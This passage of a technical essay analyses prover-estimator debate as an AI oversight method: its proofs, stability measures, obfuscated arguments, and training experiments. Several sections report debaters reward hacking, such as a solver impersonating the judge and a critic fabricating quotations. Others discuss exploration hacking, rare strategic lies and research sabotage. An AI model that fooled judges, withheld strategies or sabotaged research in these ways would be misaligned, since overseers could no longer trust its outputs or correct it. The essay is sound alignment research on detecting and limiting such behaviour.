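The exact result allows the honest prover to lack a stable argument for a small share ε of the questions and to be unable to answer all the subclaims for another ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the tolerance η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and require that neither side could gain that much by playing differently. The prover then gives wrong answers to less than 5ε of the questions. The two kinds of exception account for 2ε of this, the tolerance for another ε, and the imperfect play of both sides for the remaining 2ε. If ε is 1%, the prover is right about more than 95% of the questions.

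Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover during training, so that the prover learns from debates with an estimator that has already adapted to its current strategy. If both learned at the same speed, the prover might be rewarded for a new way of hiding errors until the estimator adapted to it.

### A good estimator exists, but training has to find it

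The procedure for constructing the estimator compares its probabilities with the right answers at every correction, but nobody has those answers when the questions are too hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their algorithm "cannot be run", because each step needs the truth, which only exponential computation could provide. They use the algorithm to show that a limited number of corrections would be enough. The theorem therefore proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but doesn't give developers a way to obtain it.

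In the medical example, a hospital eventually learns which patients survived, so Dwork and colleagues can build their predictor from samples of real outcomes. In a debate, developers learn only whether one small claim at the bottom of the tree is true, not the right answers to the subclaims above it. All the rewards in earlier rounds depend on the estimator's own probabilities.

This may reveal little if the estimator is overconfident. Suppose it gives the program with the hidden bug a 100% chance of being correct, and also gives 100% to every block and every smaller piece. These estimates are wrong but consistent with one another. A prover that knows there is a bug somewhere can call the estimates too high in every round, but it gains nothing until the human judge looks at a piece of code. If the prover has to guess which piece to choose, it will almost never pick the faulty one. The rewards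 favour an estimator that recognises the program as faulty, but training would rarely show the estimator why.

The estimator may avoid this mistake for other reasons. A model that already understands what a failed test means will doubt the program before any debate. Developers would then rely on what the model learned earlier and on its tendency to apply that knowledge in the debate. This could work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

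Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stability to make useful feedback less rare. They estimate that with stable arguments, training gets a useful signal after on the order of ρᵈ debates, while an opponent who guesses in ordinary recursive debate needs qᵈ. With ten subclaims (q), six rounds (d) and ρ = 2, that is roughly 64 debates instead of a million. In the example with the overconfident estimator, the argument is purely conjunctive and ρ is 10, so ρᵈ equals qᵈ.

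They also suggest that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded, since a prover that often gives wrong answers should earn less than a known threshold. But this only holds if the estimator has learned to play well. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, the initial reward for a right answer is about 0.0156. If the estimator's last probability is predictably off by two percentage points, the prover gains 0.02 from that error alone. A high average reward could therefore come from an honest prover or a weak estimator, and developers can't measure the estimator's errors on questions whose answers they don't know.

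No theorem yet shows that ordinary training leads to the equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that, in a trial with language models, equilibrium incentives didn't reliably lead to equilibria that the models could learn.

### What the estimator costs

The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q. Each additional subclaim multiplies the factor 2^(3q) by eight, because the proof represents a probability for every possible combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep q constant and handle longer arguments by adding rounds.

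Each extra round also multiplies the number of steps by at least ρ², because the equilibrium result requires a tolerance of ε/ρ^(d+1) and the formula for the number of steps has the square of this tolerance in its denominator. For ten subclaims, five rounds, ρ = 2, ε = 1% and a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 10²² steps before constant factors. A machine running a trillion steps per second would need about 350 years, and some of those steps are complete runs of the prover.

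The alternative is to check every leaf, as in doubly-efficient debate. An extra round multiplies the number of leaves by q and the estimator's computation by a little more than ρ². By this formula, prover-estimator debate saves computation only if ρ² is smaller than q and the tree is large enough to make up for the initial computation. With the figures above, that happens at about 10⁵³ leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a polynomial saving over writing out the whole argument, but their result describes how the computation grows and is of little use for judging arguments of ordinary size.

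These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model may need far less. A language model has already learned many of the patterns that the procedure would have to add one correction at a time. It also doesn't have to list all 1,024 combinations, because in the 2025 version of the protocol the estimator could give each subclaim a probability that depended on the earlier ones. In the example with one faulty block, it would give the first block a 9/10 chance of being fine. If the first is fine, the second has an 8/9 chance, then the third has a 7/8 chance, and so on. If the first nine are fine, the tenth has a zero chance. These ten probabilities describe the case in which exactly one block is faulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting a model's probabilities by sampling several answers or by using the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer.

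The prover's access to the estimator also affects how much computation the estimator needs. In the proof, a test uses only the estimates for the question under debate. Dwork and colleagues show that predictions become much harder to construct if an auditor can also query the predictor on cases the auditor chooses. In their construction for that setting, the predictor's size can grow exponentially with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted margin of error. Under a common assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, they prove that no general method can keep the size polynomial.

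A prover would have this kind of access if it could test many subclaims on a copy of the estimator before making its argument, and the compute bound for prover-estimator debate wouldn't apply in that case. If both debaters are copies of one model, the prover may be able to predict the estimator's answers without asking.

### An average over questions

The soundness theorem limits the prover's average reward over a fixed distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim the judge can tell who is right in every debate. The reward from a single debate is imperfectly related to whether the prover's answer was correct, so training has to rely on the average.

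The estimator can therefore be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as the prover can't pick out such questions and predict the direction of the error. In the example with the patients, it could be off by 50 percentage points every time. In a debate about such a question, the protocol prevents the prover from getting more reward than its information justifies, but it can't produce an answer that neither system has.

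An average also allows rare lies. A prover that lies about one question in a hundred loses only about 1% of its initial rewards, which the equilibrium result allows when ε is 1%. The lies could be about the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage. Developers could give those questions more weight in training, but only if they knew in advance which ones they were. The theorem also doesn't cover questions from a different distribution, because the estimator's corrections depend on patterns in the questions used to construct it.

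The proof also assumes that the final human judgement is correct. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. He suspected that the prover could then trap the estimator, since the prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue.

The ten-block program shows how such a trap could work. Suppose the judge can't recognise the bug and would call every block correct. If the estimator gives each block 0.9, the prover can pick any block, say "too low", and gain 0.1. If the estimator predicts the judge's mistake and gives every block 1, these estimates imply that the whole program is correct. That contradicts its opening estimate of 0, and the prover gains from the contradiction. The estimator can avoid both losses only by rating the program correct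 from the start, which rewards the prover for the wrong answer.

Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He regards debate as a faster way of evaluating a very large tree of human judgements. If people's biases make the result of the full tree unsafe, reaching that result faster doesn't help. He thought a protocol might be able to withstand some kinds of systematic error, but prover-estimator debate has no such protection.

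Barnes wrote in the same discussion that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works on debate, asked whether she was concerned that the mere existence of a small estimator might be too weak a result to matter in practice. She replied that she had always considered obfuscation a completeness problem, because the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated.

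## Which true arguments prover-estimator debate rejects

Prover-estimator debate limits what a prover can earn from false answers, whatever argument it uses, but it guarantees an honest prover its reward only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can cause only a small error about its conclusion. The number ρ measures how much the errors can grow. If the estimator's distribution gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε, it gets the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, however its errors are arranged. For example, if ρ = 3 and each subclaim is wrong at most 2% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 6% of the time.

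### A correct program and a false suspicion

If the program with ten blocks has no bugs and the prover knows this, a dishonest estimator can still give the same estimates an honest one would give for a program with one hidden bug. It gives "no bugs" a probability of 0 and each block a 0.9 chance of being fine, then divides each piece's chance of a bug among its parts at every further split. The estimates stay consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the splits. After five splits, the estimate for each piece is 0.99999. The human judge checks one piece and finds it correct, and the prover gains 0.00001.

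If the developers set the reward weights for ρ = 2, an honest prover should earn at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. It earns far less on this program because the argument is conjunctive and its real ρ is 10. Against this estimator, a prover that falsely admitted to a bug would collect the whole initial reward. The estimator could stop that by rating the program as correct, but once the prover told the truth again, the estimator could go back to its false suspicion, and the prover would again earn almost nothing.

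### How an honest prover recovers its losses

An honest prover answers the question correctly, says truthfully whether each estimate is too low or too high, and always pursues the subclaim with the largest error. When the weights match the argument's real ρ, this prover gets its guaranteed reward on average.

Let e₀ be the error in the estimator's opening probability. If the right answer is "yes" and the estimator gives it 70%, e₀ is 0.3. Let e₁ be the largest error among the first set of subclaims, e₂ the largest in the next set, and so on up to e_d, the error that remains just before the human judgement.

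In the first round, the prover's bet pays the amount by which the error about the claim shrinks. The old error was e₀, and stability limits the new one to ρe₁, so the bet pays at least e₀ − ρe₁ on average. The round has weight 1/ρ^d, which makes the reward at least

e₀/ρ^d − e₁/ρ^(d−1).

By the same reasoning, the second round pays at least

e₁/ρ^(d−1) − e₂/ρ^(d−2).

The second round adds back the amount subtracted in the first. Each later round does the same for the round before it, and the human judgement, which has weight 1 and is correct by assumption, adds back the last term, e_d. This leaves e₀/ρ^d plus the initial reward, which averages (1 − e₀)/ρ^(d+1). Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

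With ρ = 3 and two rounds, the weights are 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and 1, and the guaranteed reward is 1/27, or 0.037. If the right answer is "yes", the prover's average rewards against four estimators are:

| What the estimator does | Initial reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "yes" 100% and stays honest | 0.037 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Gives "yes" 10%, then is honest about the subclaims | 0.004 | +0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |
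| Gives "yes" 10%, then spreads its error as thinly as it can | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | +0.100 | 0.104 |
| Gives "yes" 90%, denies the claim in round 1, is honest in round 2 | 0.033 | −0.100 | +0.111 | 0 | 0.044 |

The last estimator takes 0.1 from the prover in round 1. But to deny the claim completely, it has to be wrong about some subclaim with probability at least one third. The prover pursues that subclaim when the stakes are three times as high, so the estimator loses least by telling the truth from the start.

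### The mistake in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depended on the randomly drawn answers to earlier subclaims. If the prover pursued a subclaim, the next round used that subclaim's conditional probability as the estimate to bet on.

The random draws can differ from the truth. In the program with one faulty block, the draws label the first nine blocks fine one time in ten, and an honest estimator must then assign the tenth zero probability of being fine. But the tenth block is actually fine nine times in ten. A prover that calls the estimate too low therefore gains 0.9 on average, before weighting, even if it doesn't know where the bug is.

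The completeness proof had a related gap. Its definition of stability assumed accurate estimates after every possible series of draws, but the honest prover could challenge only the estimates for the series that occurred.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this in a July 2026 version by using marginal probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true under the estimator's joint distribution, regardless of how the other subclaims are drawn. The tenth block's marginal probability is 0.9, the same as every other block's, so the prover's unearned gain disappears.

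The correction also changed what an argument has to achieve. The 2025 definition required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving described an argument in which an estimator that gives each subclaim 90% should give the main claim, say, 95%. Three favourable studies can do this if the estimator's errors about them are independent. If it is wrong about each study 10% of the time, it is wrong about the majority only 2.8% of the time. But a dishonest estimator can deny two studies together 15% of the time, choosing each of the three pairs equally often. It is still wrong about each study 10% of the time, but it is now wrong about the majority 15% of the time, so ρ is 1.5. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't fall below 1, because the estimator can always be wrong about everything at once.

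The rewards now grow more slowly too. Under the 2025 rules, they had to grow by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) per round, which is 80 for ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½. In the corrected version, the factor is ρ.

### From broad majorities to chains of steps

Suppose that a claim is true if more than half of 300 studies support it, and 200 do. To reverse the conclusion, the estimator has to deny 50 of the 200. It can divide them into four groups of 50 and deny one group at a time, each with probability 1%. Each study is then wrong 1% of the time and the conclusion 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. For a large number of studies with a share p in favour, the formula is

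ρ = p / (p − ½).

A narrow majority is far less stable than a broad one:

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority of many studies, 90% in favour | 2.25 |
| Majority of many studies, two thirds in favour | 4 |
| Majority of many studies, 51% in favour | 51 |
| Majority of nine subclaims, six true | 3 |
| Conjunctive argument with q true steps | q |

When six out of nine subclaims are true, the fraction is also two thirds, but ρ is 3. The estimator can't deny one and a half subclaims, so it has to deny two, and the six true subclaims make only three separate pairs.

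Computer scientists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all changed. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines the measure as the largest total weight the blocks can have if, for every answer, the blocks containing it weigh at most 1 in total. For the nine subclaims, giving weight 1 to each of three non-overlapping pairs makes the total 3. No other distribution gives a higher total, because every block includes at least two of the six true subclaims.

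Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, report that this measure equals randomised certificate complexity up to a constant factor. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines that complexity as the smallest number of answers that a checker who chooses at random can expect to read when confirming a result, so ρ is roughly the number of spot checks it takes to confirm the conclusion. If a checker looks at each of the six true subclaims with probability one half, they make three checks on average and catch any change that reverses the majority at least three times in four. In a chain of ten steps, by contrast, three random checks miss a single changed step 70% of the time.

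A conjunctive argument is unstable only when all its steps are true. If one step is false, the estimator can judge the conclusion true only by getting that step wrong, and errors elsewhere make no difference, so ρ is 1. A prover that knows which block contains a bug can therefore easily show that the program is faulty, but it is much harder to show that no block contains one.

### What a stable argument saves, and what it costs

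Suppose a debate lasts five rounds and every claim rests on nine subclaims. Six of the nine are true, and a majority decides whether the claim holds. The training signal is then on the order of 1 in 3⁵, or 1 in 243. An opponent who picks a path at random would find a single false leaf in 1 of 9⁵ debates, or 1 in 59,049. If every claim needed all nine subclaims, ρ would be 9, and prover-estimator debate would do no better than random search.

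Short conjunctive arguments still work. For example, the proof that RSA-2048 is composite is fully conjunctive but rests on only two claims. Even a proof with 243 steps gives about as strong a signal as the argument above, which has 59,049 leaves. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described stability and compactness as requirements that trade off against each other. She wrote that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

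Arguments from large bodies of evidence are difficult for the estimator because the computation it needs grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims in a round. The factor 2^(3q) is about 134 million for nine subclaims and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a hundred studies if each study is a subclaim. The prover would have to divide the studies into small groups and argue about the groups first.

Smaller groups give a weaker signal, but the estimator needs much less computation. A tree with 59,049 leaves can have five rounds of nine subclaims or ten rounds of three. If all the subclaims are true and a majority decides each claim, the signal is about 1 in 19 with groups of nine and 1 in 58 with groups of three. By the theorem's formula, the estimator needs about 30,000 times less computation with groups of three. Grouping can also change the answer. Four favourable studies out of nine are a minority,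 but they can form a majority in two of three groups, so the rules would have to fix the groups in advance to stop the prover from choosing convenient ones.

### More evidence for each step

The 2025 version had a theorem to the effect that adding evidence for every step can make a long chain stable. It replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If each of ten steps had three favourable studies, and each study had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

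The same construction doesn't make the chain stable under the corrected definition. The estimator can pick at most one step, choosing each with probability 1%, and deny all the evidence for that step. Each study is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. ρ stays at 10 or more however much evidence each step has.

The theorem also required the evidence to be independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge could tell if it was. A forum essay, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when it isn't. Its author writes that nobody who works on debate had checked it, but the basic calculation is simple. Suppose that every piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time, always because of the same hidden flaw. A majority vote is then also wrong 1% of the time, however many votes it has. Checking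 the pieces one by one doesn't reveal the shared flaw, because each is as reliable as an independent piece would be. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors makes any amount of evidence no more informative than 100 independent pieces.

The corrected definition doesn't assume that the estimator's errors are independent, but it still assumes that the rule for combining the evidence gives the right answer. If 200 of 300 studies share a flaw, the argument for their conclusion is as stable as it would be if they were sound.

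### What rejecting delicate arguments costs

The honest physics trees of 2020 were long and fairly conjunctive. Prover-estimator debate gives such arguments little or no guaranteed reward, so it rejects them along with the obfuscated arguments they resembled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring towards safety, since the limit on a dishonest prover's reward doesn't depend on stability. They also consider an argument unreliable if a tiny change in the probability of one subclaim can overturn it. Researchers doing a meta-analysis check for this by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the result changes.

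That is a good reason to distrust a majority of 51 studies to 49, but a poor reason to distrust a proof, because removing a necessary step breaks even a valid proof. Whether rejection is safe also depends on the question. Developers can wait if the prover can't establish that a new system is safe to release, but people could die if they reject an AI system's correct, delicate argument that a dam is about to fail.

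Barnes didn't think the result should change views on obfuscation much. She also called the paper's title, which implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation, "a bit misleading". She expected the title to change in the next version, but the July 2026 version kept it. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano published in 2020. Their problem was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and they had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

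Pfau thought the result should matter a lot to most people who know about obfuscated arguments. If obfuscation threatens only completeness, a dishonest debater can't use it to win, and the remaining danger is that honest debaters fail to establish true answers. The disagreement depends largely on what people believed before the result. The theorem is reassuring to someone who feared that debate would train systems to hide errors. Barnes wanted to know how many true answers a judge would lose by discarding suspicious arguments, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

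She saw some hope that the loss would be small. Her recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and honest debaters might usually have a short, stable argument. The 2020 debaters could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for the translation.

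Barnes also hoped for a protocol that accepts a long, delicate argument if the debaters could easily have found any flaw in it. In the RSA-2048 debate, the debaters can use their mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a lemma is correct, but not to find which interval contains a factor. Prover-estimator debate makes no use of this difference. A chain of 1,000 true steps has a ρ of 1,000 whether the debaters could spot a false step at once or not at all.

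An honest prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims. Irving pointed out in the same discussion that without this requirement, stability would be easy to obtain. One could rewrite a question using the arithmetic behind IP = PSPACE, which makes a false claim wrong at almost every point, and so get any amount of independent evidence. But this wouldn't help a prover that couldn't work out the answers at those points.

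### Proofs for a proof checker, evidence for debate

Developers could send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keep debate for questions on which evidence accumulates. A conjunctive argument of any length that Lean can process then becomes a single reliable answer.

Treating verified steps as settled can greatly reduce ρ. Suppose the claim that a bridge can carry a certain load depends on 1,000 calculation steps and three measurements. As a single conjunctive argument, it has a ρ of 1,003. If Lean has verified the calculation and the rules treat it as settled, the estimator can be wrong only about the measurements, and ρ falls to 3. If each measurement rests on a majority of nine tests, and six of them support it, ρ is also 3 in the next round.

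A Lean proof can't establish that the equations describe the actual bridge. A human has to judge that, so it goes back into the debate as a fourth premise and raises ρ to 4. Someone also has to write out the whole formal proof, so the limit on length in doubly-efficient debate applies again. Many conjunctive arguments are not mathematical. If a company's right to cancel a contract depends on how a court would read each of twenty clauses, nobody can prove the readings in Lean, and strong evidence about nineteen of them doesn't make up for a mistake about the twentieth.

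Pfau proposed a test on the border between proof and judgement. The question is whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, and Lean would accept both. The debaters then have to argue over which proof is more natural or clearer, much as researchers do when they advise each other on what to try next. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

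## Attempts to train language models by debate

The theorem about prover-estimator debate guarantees that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one. Guan and Hou tried to train small language models as prover and estimator. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

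Both roles started from the same model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations:

1. The two models held three full debates about each claim in a batch.
2. Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the graders' verdicts on the subclaims.
3. In every fifth iteration, they also adjusted the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A penalty discouraged the prover from moving far from the original model.

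Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost exactly like its starting model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the last subclaim did not directly connect to the one it was supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

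Guan and Hou call these failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", meaning that the protocol's rewards don't lead this kind of training towards honest play. But they also write that small models, shallow trees and the lack of direct training in splitting claims probably contributed, and that the graders' verdicts were noisy.

These limitations explain the results at least as well. The estimator didn't learn from the game's rewards, so its failure is weak evidence about them. It learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, which is more help than it would get on questions nobody can grade. The prover had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and each update carried a penalty for change, so it isn't surprising that the prover barely changed.

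A better test of the structural claim would start with an estimator that already gives good probabilities and a prover that splits claims sensibly, then check whether the game's rewards make them worse. Guan and Hou propose a similar order for future work, with tests of obfuscation last. They planted no hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation, and they don't think their results refute the protocol.

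Reading questions are also a poor place to look for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that the debaters can't find even with everything in front of them. In QuALITY debates, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them, the debaters can read a full text, but the judge sees only short verified quotations from it. An honest debater can usually refute a lie by finding the right sentence in a few thousand words. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text, while Kenton and others (2024) found no consistent benefit when no text was hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, after an attempt in 2023 had brought no significant gain.

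### When the critic fools the judge

A large training run has too many debates to pay people to judge them all, so developers will probably use a model as the judge. A model trained to satisfy such a judge often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a debate opponent prevents this. They chose competition-style mathematics problems and kept the correct answers out of the debate rewards so that they could use those answers to measure accuracy.

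One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her answer, and Bob's was the share against it.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues based the rewards on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures, although the gain was only about two percentage points.

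Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

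They compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on easier mathematics problems. There too, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. With a small Llama model as judge, the critic used harsh, emotive language to call correct solutions incomplete or wrong. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving, possibly because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted. The published curves for this experiment come from a single random seed.

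In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, and Bob's job is to attack it as hard as possible, like a defence attorney whose client may be guilty. But they admit that a word limit might also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. They present the work as research, name debate on less clear-cut tasks as a next step, and don't claim that Google DeepMind trains a released model this way.

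### Why these tricks are not obfuscation

None of the tricks in these experiments is obfuscation in the strict sense. If Bob invents a quotation, either debater can find the error by checking Alice's solution, and a judge who is fooled has misjudged a claim it was shown. With an obfuscated argument, the judge could be right about every claim it sees and still reach the wrong verdict, because nobody knows which claim to show it.

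Late in training, Alice still skipped steps, and a skipped step could hide an error that neither debater could find. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy only by the final answer, so their figures don't show how often this happened. Unlike in recursive debate, finding one false step wasn't enough to settle a debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right even if the reasoning was flawed. The judge might have to solve the problem itself.

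In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers, either to say whether a solution was right or to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Bob learned to do the first accurately but improved slowly at the second. Bob may have recognised that a solution was wrong without being able to find the error, or it may have named the error and failed to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether Bob's critiques identified the faulty step.

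*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic facing an obfuscated argument can easily meet this condition because it knows that the conclusion is false, but it still can't show the judge a false step.

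Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models and selected those that a weaker judge favoured most, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. On some programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the best critiques brought no significant further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train along with the solver.

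Arcadia Alignment suggests that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a better critic to make a difference. Whether a better critic helps is important for obfuscation because a solver may learn to make errors that a fixed critic doesn't find. But the method is too expensive for deep trees. For each question, the researchers drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. One more round with 20 replies would bring the total to about a million calls and, at the same price per call, about $10,000.

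People may be better judges of debate than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but didn't improve when they heard from a single adviser. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The human results are encouraging for oversight, but each debater had only three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden error.

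### Errors planted in papers and proofs

Outside research on debate, several groups have measured how well models locate planted errors. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes, leaving 713 altered papers. Five models then listed the passages most likely to contain a major error. GPT-5 did best, listing the altered passage in its top three in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed it in its top ten in 19.8%. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

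These errors were hidden but not obfuscated, because the model that made the change could have pointed to it and a more careful reader might have found it. Such errors still matter for prover-estimator debate, where the estimator needs the prover's knowledge. The results of Xi and colleagues suggest that the finished text alone may not provide that knowledge, and that the estimator may have to see how the prover produced the text.

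Errors are harder to find in longer arguments. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, took real mathematical proofs and changed one line in each, for example by reversing an inequality. They asked models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply for longer proofs, although half the proofs in the collection have no more than about 16 lines. The data were noisy, and the models also misjudged unaltered proofs, so some failures were unrelated to the planted errors.

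The same researchers also found long, mostly correct arguments that nobody had designed to mislead. They gave models a list of a network's connections and asked them to find a path through it. They then read the reasoning in 20 cases where the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported that there was no path. In 15 of them, the model had overlooked a listed connection and then reasoned correctly along the wrong branch. A debater could therefore produce an argument with one bad step by accident, and a reward for winning might then reinforce it. The error here was easy to confirm because anyone could look up the overlooked connection in the list.

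Real errors would be more convincing than planted ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes SPOT, a benchmark of real errors taken from published papers with corrections or retractions. But such a collection can only include errors that someone has found, so it leaves out the ones that matter for obfuscation, which nobody can find. Planting errors avoids this bias.

### What developers would need to show

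Developers who want to show that a system is safe enough for a certain use can write a safety case, which sets out their claims and the evidence for each. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system runs in a datacentre with no outside connection and takes on tasks that would need 5 to 15 days of human work. The danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims:

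1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to the best available strategies.
2. Debaters that play this well rarely give wrong answers.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim needs a proof that good debaters are possible with a feasible amount of computation, and evidence that training has found them. Rewards that have stopped rising aren't enough evidence, because a model might avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might not use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward then falls a lot, Bob hadn't been playing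 as well as it could.

Kenton and colleagues ran a limited check of this kind by having Alice and Bob debate slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither side gained consistently from more training. But the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, and the check can't detect a strategy that every version missed.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure called M, in which simulated human judges examine every path through the argument tree. M would take too much computation to run, but developers would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. Obfuscated arguments can make the answers differ, since M would reach the false leaf and the debate might not. Developers would also need evidence that M is usually right, such as trial debates on questions with known answers. Finally, they would need evidence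 that small errors don't change M's result, which is the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence of this stability.

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the prover-estimator paper appeared. That paper's theorems now supply part of the proof, for stable arguments and a judge who makes no mistakes. The training experiments add little to the rest of the case, because none of them shows a prover and an estimator learning to play well. Buhl and colleagues list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted", and they conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

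### How to measure obfuscation directly

To measure obfuscation, an experimenter has to know where the flaw is when the debaters don't. The debate about a composite number meets this condition if the experimenter makes the number by multiplying two secret primes. One debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,024 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Only the claim about the interval containing the smaller prime is false. For comparison, the experimenter also uses primes about as large as the composite number, for which all 1,024 claims are true.

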